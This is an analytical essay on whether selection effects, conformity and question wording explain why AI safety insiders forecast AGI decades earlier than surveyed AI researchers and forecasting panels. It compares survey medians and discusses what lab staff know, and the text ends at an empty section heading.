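# Selection effects and the "Bay Area bubble" critique of short AI timelines

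## What the critique claims

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive depend heavily on who makes them. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most work. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, gave a median date of 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 that spring among the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The safety leaders may know something that the panel's experts do not. Another explanation, the "Bay Area bubble" critique, is that people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who go to work on it, many of them around San Francisco, so their agreement is weaker evidence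 than it looks.

### Timelines, medians and definitions

An AI timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. People usually state it as a median, the year by which they see a 50% chance of arrival. Someone with a median of 2040 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2040 as to arrive later or never, but can still see a fair chance of it arriving in the next three years. A group's median is the middle value of its members' medians. Short timelines put AGI within about the next ten years.

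LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. On that assumption, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

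The two groups were also forecasting different events. For the safety leaders, AGI meant systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's definition excludes physical work but requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Each definition is stricter than the other in some respects, so the gap between 2033 and 2050 cannot be treated as a measure of bias.

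Two further terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans do. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so FAOL ought to come no later than HLMI. But in 2023 respondents placed it almost seventy years later, which suggests that the wording of a question can greatly change the dates people give.

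### The argument in four steps

The critique is about insiders, meaning people who work at AI safety organisations or at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Its full form has four premises.

1. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to become insiders.
2. What selects them is partly disposition, and not only knowledge.
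3. Comparable people outside forecast later dates.
4. The outsiders' forecasts are the better guide, or should at least pull ours later.

The conclusion is that agreement among insiders overstates how near AGI is.

Premise 1 is easy to believe, since somebody who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to give up a career for an organisation that prepares for it. But the premise alone doesn't make the believers' views less reliable. Oncologists are presumably more inclined than the rest of us to think cancer treatable, and nobody trusts them less for it. A person might study the growth of computing power, conclude that AGI is close, and apply to a lab for that reason. Selection of this kind would fill the lab with people who have evidence for their belief.

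The critique therefore needs premise 2. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives an early version of it, in which a person's general optimism, as well as their expertise, shapes their forecast and draws them into the field. If so, some of the agreement within the field existed before anyone there looked at the evidence.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "comparable". A later forecast from someone who has never followed AI is weak evidence for the critique. The critic needs people who know as much as the insiders but did not join them, and such people are scarce because much of the knowledge about the newest models comes from working on them. Premise 4 has a separate problem, which is that outsiders are also a selected group, since people who found AGI implausible chose other work. A critic has to explain why that selection distorts forecasts less, or else accept the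 weaker half of the premise and average the two groups' forecasts.

The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a hundred insiders who agree count as fewer than a hundred independent judgements, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to support it. The strong reading is that the insiders' dates are too early, which requires all four premises.

### Who makes it, and in what form

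Critics seldom set out every step of their argument. One popular version is about the audience more than the forecasters. People are more likely to repeat a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028 than one that puts it some time in the next century, because the earlier date is more exciting. Anyone who learns about timelines from podcasts, social media and friends therefore hears a biased sample and may mistake it for expert opinion. Critics usually advise reading expert surveys instead. This filter-bubble argument is modest, and it would hold even if every forecaster were level-headed.

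In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere extended the point from forecasts to arguments. Sempere observed that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time building convincing arguments about AGI, while no community had spent as much time looking for counterarguments. People who find the idea absurd when they first hear it don't spend years refuting it. A fellow member of the forecasting group Samotsvety compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded visitor finds the common objections already answered. Sempere's main target was high estimates of the danger from AI, but the mechanism applies equally to arguments about timelines.

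Sempere also noted that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is riskier, and took this as a sign of social pressure. On this account, leaders there may equate arguments for shorter timelines with rationality, which rewards newcomers for finding them persuasive. Removing people from their normal surroundings also makes them more willing to accept unusual beliefs, true or false. This is conformity, a change in people after they arrive, whereas premises 1 and 2 concern who arrives. An observer who sees only that people agree will struggle to tell the two effects apart, and either one makes the agreement less informative. Sempere's evidence was personal, largely from rationality camps and the circle around them between 2016 and 2019, and Sempere acknowledged that perhaps nobody still held the views in question.

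The best-known name for the shared outlook, the "San Francisco Consensus", comes from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who reports it with some sympathy. It holds that AI will begin to improve itself and that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, will follow. In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Schmidt wrote that many of those leading the development of AI expected superintelligence within two to five years. At Harvard in December 2025, he gave four years for AI that learns from itself, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). In a March 2026 talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he gave San Francisco's figure for superintelligence as two to three years. He said there that the name fits because everyone in San Francisco believes this, then added "everyone I know, anyway", which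 limits the claim to his own acquaintances, the kind of selective sample that critics object to.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, drew the same contrast. Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes Karpathy's remark that his timelines are "5-10X pessimistic" by the standards of "your neighborhood SF AI house party". Karpathy expects AGI to take about a decade, so the remark, taken literally, implies that the partygoers expect it in one or two years. The remark is a joke and nobody should use it as data, but it does show that someone can work at a frontier lab and still expect AGI later than others in the local AI scene do.

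The Curve is an annual AI conference in Berkeley. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in the newsletter Understanding AI that many of those present in October 2025 were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is close. Lee took part in a role-playing exercise run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself. Fewer attendees thought AI practically useless, although Lee shared a panel with Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, by Eli Pariser (2026), who also wrote *The Filter Bubble*, describes a few hundred lab executives, researchers, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists in one homey venue. Both accounts are good evidence that the labs and the safety organisations share a social world, but a visitor cannot see how that world affects anyone's forecasts.

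*What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) uses self-driving cars as a precedent for an industry talking itself into early dates. It likens the mood in AI to that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Premise 1 also applied to Lee, a journalist who had begun covering driverless cars more thoroughly a year earlier, believing they were on the verge of large-scale commercial use.

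If living among believers shortens people's AI timelines, living among sceptics presumably lengthens them. Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, contrasts San Francisco with an "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the railway line between Washington and Boston. Its members are mostly economists at big banks, government institutions and think tanks, and they regard AI as an important technology that is unlikely to transform life abruptly soon. Pethokoukis works at a Washington think tank and regularly looks for evidence that this caution is excessive, as a check on possible bias. Premise 4 therefore needs a reason to trust one coast over the other.

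The press prefers a simpler contrast, between the heads of AI companies and everybody else. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, from late 2025, is typical. It set LEAP's experts against Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought AGI would probably come before the end of President Trump's term. The experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by the end of the decade, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. "Disagrees" is fair, though 23% is still nearly one chance in four. The contrast also treats a few chief executives as representative of the thousands of people who work under them, even though chief executives have their own reasons to name an early date.

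### Share prices and sales talk

The "Bay Area bubble" critique is easily confused with the separate claim that investors have overpaid for AI companies. When Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate in an interview in October 2025, one executive wrote that if this did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would (Fortune, 2025). Yet in the same interview Karpathy declined to say that the industry was building too many data centres, and expected it to find a use for them. Lee similarly thinks that AI companies will probably be profitable in the long run and that human-level AI is not very close. It is also possible that AGI arrives on the insiders' schedule while competition wipes out the profits that shareholders had paid for. Yarrow Bouchard, a persistent critic of short timelines, replied to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) that revenue growth so far is consistent with an investment bubble,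 and equally consistent with a set of useful, narrow products that will not lead to AGI soon.

Karpathy, by Lee's account, believes that the need to raise funds has pushed lab leaders into unrealistic promises. This may well be true, but it is a charge about sincerity, and the selection argument assumes that insiders mean what they say. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If lab leaders give early dates to raise money, they should give later ones in private, and researchers with nothing to sell should not expect AI so soon. Selection, by contrast, would lead even a researcher at a charity to give much the same date in private as in public. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing the belief in imminent superintelligence as the talk of charlatans, since many very well-informed people take it seriously. Proponents of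 the selection argument can accept that warning, because their complaint is about how such people came to be in the same community.

### How much later?

Even if all four premises hold, it does not follow that AGI is far off. They give a reason to discount the opinions of people who expect AGI soon, but the remaining evidence may still support short timelines. One of Sempere's colleagues made this point with the example of evolution, whose defenders also built up a large stock of ready answers to creationists and were right. Sempere did not think AGI soon was particularly likely, but he still put the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070 at around 40%.

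The outsiders' own forecasts are not very reassuring. Multiplying the LEAP experts' median 80% by their conditional 25% for 2039 gives roughly a 20% chance that AGI arrives by that year. A forecaster with a late median can also assign substantial probability to the near term. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, that yields systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two agreed that this difference was not large and that society needs a plan in either case.

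## How selection could shift a group's forecast, and how to tell it from knowledge

Selection can create a wide gap between insiders' forecasts and everyone else's even when insiders know no more than anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people have read the same papers and used the same models, but give different dates for AGI because they differ in temperament. Those who give earlier dates are more likely to take a job at a lab or a safety organisation.

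| Expected date of AGI | People | Share who become insiders | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 2045 | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 2070 | 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

About 32 people join. Nearly two thirds of them expect AGI in 2032, so the insiders' median is 2032, while the population's is 2045. The insiders' mean is about 2038, and the population's is about 2050. A visitor to these organisations would find well-read people agreeing on an early date, but their agreement would be no evidence that the date was right. Almost all of the distortion is in the insiders' forecasts, as the mean for people who stay outside is less than half a year later than the population's.

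The size of the effect depends on how much the joining rates differ. With rates of 4%, 2% and 1%, the insiders' median is 2045, the same as everyone's, and their mean is only about six years early. Showing that believers join more often therefore doesn't by itself show that the insiders' median is far off.

Selection can shift a group's forecast even if nobody is optimistic by disposition. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that forecasters who are unbiased but noisy will produce a biased field if only the most hopeful of them, whose guesses happen to come out early, enter it. Premise 2 is therefore easier to satisfy than it first appears, because random error alone can make people's forecasts differ.

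### One gap, two unknowns

Suppose that each person's forecast is the date their evidence supports, plus or minus some years for disposition, with luck counted as part of disposition. Averaging over each group gives:

**gap in mean forecasts = difference in what each group's evidence implies + difference in average disposition**

In the example, the insiders' mean is 12 years earlier, and the formula reads −12 = 0 + (−12), but the observed gap alone cannot determine both terms. The values could also be −12 and 0, if the insiders have seen something that brings the date forward by 12 years and are no more excitable than the rest. Or they could be +5 and −17, if the insiders know of obstacles that outsiders have missed but are hopeful enough to expect AGI early anyway.

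It would also help to know what insiders forecast before they joined. Someone who already said 2032 at the job interview did not get that date from the lab's secrets, but may have gotten it from careful reading. A change after joining is harder to interpret, because it could come from colleagues' influence as easily as from seeing unreleased models.

### AI Impacts and the "roughly decades"

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated analysis that supplied an early version of premise 2, AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of the bias. It used public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and sorted the forecasters into researchers working specifically on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists and others. It then converted each prediction into the year by which the forecaster seemed to think human-level AI was more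 likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median years were 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for the rest.

The samples were tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher therefore rests on 29 statements made over at least 12 years. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, described the sorting as quick and imprecise. A colleague did most of it from personal knowledge of the field, and probably knew some of the dates already. Still, about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, which is a large difference to attribute to imprecise sorting.

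AI Impacts inferred the bias from the gap between different groups' forecasts. Selection, wishful thinking, and the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take) could all make AGI researchers' dates earlier, while few things would make them later. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of selection, which accounts for at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Some of the gap must come from people outside the selected group giving dates that are too late, but they are far more numerous, so most of the bias should be in the selected group's dates, as in the worked example. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and it concluded that forecasts taken together were probably too early "by roughly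 decades".

That conclusion does not follow, because a cap of two decades is compatible with a bias of two years. The cap is also unreliable, because AI Impacts admits that expertise could explain the gap and could push forecasts either way. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, expertise makes their forecasts later, and the bias from disposition must be larger than the gap. Removing the AGI researchers altogether would move the combined forecast by only about a decade, since the median across all four groups was 2042, nine years before that of the AI researchers outside AGI. Only the comparison with the "others" gives a shift of several decades, and it rests on six statements. The direction of the bias is more believable than its size, since it is hard to imagine, as Grace found, that selection caused none of the difference.

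Grace also tried to tell the explanations apart by the shapes of the groups' distributions. The planning fallacy might shrink every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' curve resemble the early end of the other researchers' curve, and expertise might narrow the range of dates. But all three produce similar graphs, and all roughly fit the data.

AI Impacts limits its argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement. A forecaster's enthusiasm matters less when they follow an explicit procedure that others can check. But someone still has to choose the procedure, and AI Impacts thought that most predictions about AI relied heavily on judgement anyway.

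### What researchers say about the divide

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems through incremental improvement. Academics were more divided, more often named fundamental obstacles, and were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

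The study reports no median dates, so it cannot measure a gap in timelines. It is useful for the reasons people gave for the divide, which cover every term in the formula. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs, which is insider testimony for premise 1. One researcher instead credited first-hand experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what the models could do two and four years ago, and which objections have since turned out to be false. The more sceptical participants said that investors reward exaggeration. Academics also described pressure in the other direction. A PhD student said that anyone who raises these ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called scepticism a cultural habit there. If so, disposition distorts forecasts on both sides of the gap.

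The four former lab researchers come closest to a test, since they have worked inside a lab and no longer depend on one. Their views of the path were mixed, but four people are too few to settle much, and beliefs presumably influence who leaves a lab as well as who joins one. The wider sample has similar problems, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations.

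*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Safety researchers averaged 1.86, industry professionals 2.93 and academics 3.18. The safety researchers also knew more AI safety theory and slightly less about standard machine learning. Selection and the knowledge explanation both predict this link between belief, job and knowledge, so the results don't distinguish them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship. A person can also think AGI is worth worrying about now without expecting it soon.

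### What insiders know

The knowledge explanation deserves more attention than critics tend to give it. Insiders spend far more time on the question than most AI researchers do, and they see models before anyone else. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have gone to staff first.

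Buck and Anders estimate in *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that a well-connected outsider would learn as much from seeing the semi-public information available about 2.5 months in the future as from a job at a frontier lab. The median answer from lab employees Buck asked was similar. The estimate is a guess, and it concerns information that helps to make AI safe, which is not quite the same as information about when AGI will come. Employees' lead over outsiders was sometimes longer, as when OpenAI kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. But employees learn only their own company's secrets, and the success of ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it.

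Readers commenting on *How useful is the information you get* say that insiders can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than just seeing the results would. But they add that staff who are sure their company holds the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

The lead has probably grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Buck and Anders had expected the gap to widen if one company's AI began to speed up its own research. Outsiders can still see some of the results. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the news spread worldwide.

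Seeing new models months early can explain why insiders forecast dates many years sooner than outsiders do, but only for a while. The ESPAI medians listed in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. If about a year of news can bring outsiders' dates forward by 13 years, an insider who saw half of that news early could reasonably have given a date several years sooner than theirs. But once the models are released, outsiders should catch up, and their forecasts should trail insiders' by months. The actual disagreement has lasted much longer. AGI researchers in the MIRI collection already had a median of 2033 by 2015, and eight years later the median among ESPAI's respondents was still 2047. The questions and samples differ, but no lab has kept a model secret for eight years, so private access cannot explain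 such a lasting gap. It could be explained by better judgement of public evidence or by selection.

### The Wright brothers and the society of 1863

A comparison that starts from the winners will always favour enthusiasts. Defenders of insiders sometimes compare them to the Wright brothers, who thought about powered flight harder than almost anyone and succeeded where others saw no prospect. But we remember the Wrights because they succeeded, and nobody could have picked them out in advance.

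A fairer comparison is with a society that enthusiasts founded in 1863 to promote heavier-than-air flight. Its members were right that such flight was possible, but they had to wait forty years for it. A member who expected an aeroplane within ten years would have been wrong about the date by three decades, and an AI timeline forecasts only the date. The comparison would be fairer still if it included enthusiasts for technologies that never arrived. Even so, the society's members had considered how engines, sails and light frames might fit together, so their forecasts were probably better than those of engineers who had never thought about flight. AGI researchers can claim roughly the same advantage over the rest of their field.

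### Leaving, copying and working on the urgent case

A group's forecast can shift when people leave as well as when they join. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the observation that cults often come out of a failed prophecy with stronger beliefs than before. freedomandutility (2022), in *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, explains that in a crisis the least convinced members leave and the most convinced stay. In the worked example, suppose that half of the insiders who expect AGI in 2045 resign, along with everyone who expects it in 2070. The insiders' mean forecast then moves from about 2038 to about 2035, although nobody has changed their mind. Departures can also make the mean later, if the people most alarmed by a lab's progress are the ones who quit.

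Outsiders' impressions are skewed in the same way when some people keep their forecasts to themselves. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who predict early dates are more likely to announce them, whereas an anonymous survey also reaches people who have no message to promote. The difference between public statements and survey answers therefore gives a rough measure of this bias, though it doesn't account for whom the survey invites. The MIRI collection consisted of public statements, which is one more reason to distrust its medians.

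Copying makes a group's agreement weak evidence, but it does not make the forecast too early, since people can copy a late date just as easily. When 91 readers of two online forums reported in October 2022 whose views on AI timelines they relied on, they most often named themselves or one forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends saying so openly, for instance by explaining that you adopted Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about the subject most. Otherwise, a listener counts one opinion many times. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. With 100 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine, and adding more people can never raise it above ten.

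Outsiders can also mistake a choice of project for a forecast. Someone who sees a 20% chance of AGI within five years may reasonably work only on that case, because few people are ready for it and the later cases leave time to prepare. An observer who judges by the work will conclude that this person expects AGI within five years. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that of another author, Eli Lifland, was 2031, yet many readers took the year in the title as the authors' prediction. Both medians were still early by most people's standards, so these readers exaggerated a real belief. Surveys in which people give a date or a probability directly avoid this confusion.

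## What AI safety leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters forecast

If insiders give early dates because of how people become insiders, well-informed people elsewhere should give later ones (premise 3). Three surveys allow a rough test of this. The first polled people about to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for those who work on threats to humanity's survival. The second is ESPAI's 2023 round, a survey of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The third is Wave 8 of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

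| Group | Survey date | People | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Machines could do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 1,714 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 774 | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
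| Experts (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | At least 264, including superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, counting only non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | Counted in the row above | Same as for the experts | 2047, on the same condition |

ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that most questions went to a random subset of them. The LEAP figure is a minimum that counts only the experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves.

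The safety leaders give the earliest date in the table, as premise 3 implies. Their date is 14 to 83 years earlier than those in the other rows, but much of that variation is unrelated to who answered.

### The safety leaders and their invitations

The 59 safety leaders mostly agreed with one another. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a year before 2027 or after 2045. The median year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI was 2030, based on 48 answers.

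The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk are a self-selected group. One critic objected that the organisers had selected further within this group by inviting people partly because they shared a certain outlook. The critic said the organisers then told attendees to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking in AI safety. An organiser conceded that the guest list leaned towards one outlook, but said this seemed fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

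The guest list could affect timeline forecasts more than the disputed memos, which argued that the field should worry more about people using AI to seize power. That is a question of priorities and would hardly change anyone's date for AGI. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about the present harms of AI but don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. However, a broader guest list would not necessarily have produced a later median. The groups critics wanted represented included academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to expect AGI later, but also campaigners for a pause in AI development, who presumably expect it soon.

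The narrow spread of the safety leaders' forecasts also suggests that selection or copying contributed to their agreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If that general observation is right, shared information alone would probably not put half of the safety leaders within five years of each other.

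The best recent evidence on what staff at a frontier lab expect concerns milestones short of AGI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers said the same of theirs.

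The general public is a poor comparison group for premise 3 because it differs from Anthropic's staff in almost every way, including experience of AI. Among staff, 59% said that AI cut the time needed for a well-suited task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. People who have seen AI speed up their own work that much have a reason other than temperament to expect a lot from the next few years.

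### Sixty-nine years between two questions

ESPAI randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so selection cannot explain any of the 69 years between its two medians. The safety leaders' and LEAP experts' forecasts are only 17 years apart. Changing the question within one survey therefore moved the median about four times as far as changing the group.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to consider four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of one that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL can't come later because it also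 requires economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues suggest.

Even for the same event, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years from the first half's answers and within 34 years from the second half's.

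Respondents to the Summit survey were asked for a year, so they should be compared with the AI researchers who also named one. The medians should also be calculated the same way. The safety leaders' 2033 is the middle one of 59 answers. Grace and colleagues got 2047 by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. Among researchers who named a year, the middle answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, or 2043 and 2093.

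The median safety leader's forecast for HLMI is ten years earlier than the median researcher's. It is still well within the range of researchers' opinions, since about 15% of researchers gave 2030 or earlier. For FAOL, the gap is 60 years. Only about 15% of researchers put FAOL in 2043 or earlier, whereas all the safety leaders gave 2045 or earlier for their version of AGI.

Neither comparison is exact. The Summit survey defines an automatable job nearly word for word as ESPAI's FAOL question does, which is a reason to prefer the comparison with the larger gap. But FAOL covers every occupation, while the Summit survey's 90% threshold leaves out the jobs hardest to automate, which ESPAI's respondents had just been asked to imagine. The safety leaders forecast earlier dates in both comparisons, so the evidence supports the direction of premise 3 much better than its size.

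Readers usually see only the smaller gap because, as Adamczewski found, reports of ESPAI quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. His analysis pools the two questions and gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Part of the change comes from a different averaging method, and he is not confident that it is an improvement. He is more confident that reports should show how much researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. A median hides nearly all of this disagreement, and very few researchers hold the view summarized as "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047".

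These answers are also three years old, and AI researchers' forecasts have been changing. The HLMI median barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, before falling sharply in 2023. The FAOL median went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116 over the same surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers ESPAI's 2024 round, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If AI researchers' dates have kept moving earlier, some of the gap between them and the safety leaders exists because the safety leaders answered more than two years after the 2023 round.

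### When most of a panel agrees

LEAP avoids the problem of dates, since its eighth wave came only two or three months after the Summit survey. But its medians, unlike the safety leaders', are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

The 62.5% point is halfway between the 50% point, at 2050, and the 75% point, at 2065, so the year to compare with the safety leaders' 2033 is about 2057. The same calculation for a 25% chance gives 0.25 / 0.8 = 31.25%, or roughly 2042, compared with the safety leaders' 2030. The two groups differ by about 24 years on when AGI becomes as likely as not, and by about 12 years on when it reaches a 25% chance.

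Part of this gap, too, comes from the question. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary uses the 90th-percentile professional as the threshold, but a footnote refers to the first year when a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a panellist who had the footnote in mind could reasonably have given a later date.

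LEAP's panellists were also forecasting one another's judgements, and most of them might not agree that AGI exists until some time after somebody builds it. The requirement that the system be commercial may add to the delay. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If a lab built AGI in 2035 and told nobody, the event the safety leaders were forecasting could already have happened, while the one LEAP's panellists were forecasting had not.

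LEAP's exclusion of manual work, by contrast, makes its dates earlier. Several safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates if their question had excluded it too, one of them by one to three years. On balance, LEAP's wording probably makes its dates later, but it is hard to believe that a panel would take two decades to notice AGI after it was built, so most of the 24-year difference looks like real disagreement.

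### What the 23% meant

The habit of asking panellists about each other led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result from LEAP's first wave, in 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match. The institute reported the experts' forecast for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance they gave that scenario of happening, and journalists compared this figure with the predictions of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

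*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) illustrates the problem with an election forecast. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%. Similarly, a panellist could be almost certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasters, and that the results could still be read as the probability that each scenario fits best. After another critic, who writes as titotal, took up the point, the institute reworded the result. By 2 December 2025, the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure is therefore an expected share of votes, not the probability of that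 scenario.

The eighth wave's question on AGI does not have this flaw, because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no outcome.

The same critic also objected that even the slow scenario had AI handling half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists couldn't choose stagnation, and such a high minimum may have nudged them towards expecting more progress. The author answered that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The worry about anchoring is reasonable, but anchoring would make LEAP's experts look closer to the insiders than they are, so it can't explain the gap between the two groups.

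### Superforecasters have overtaken the experts

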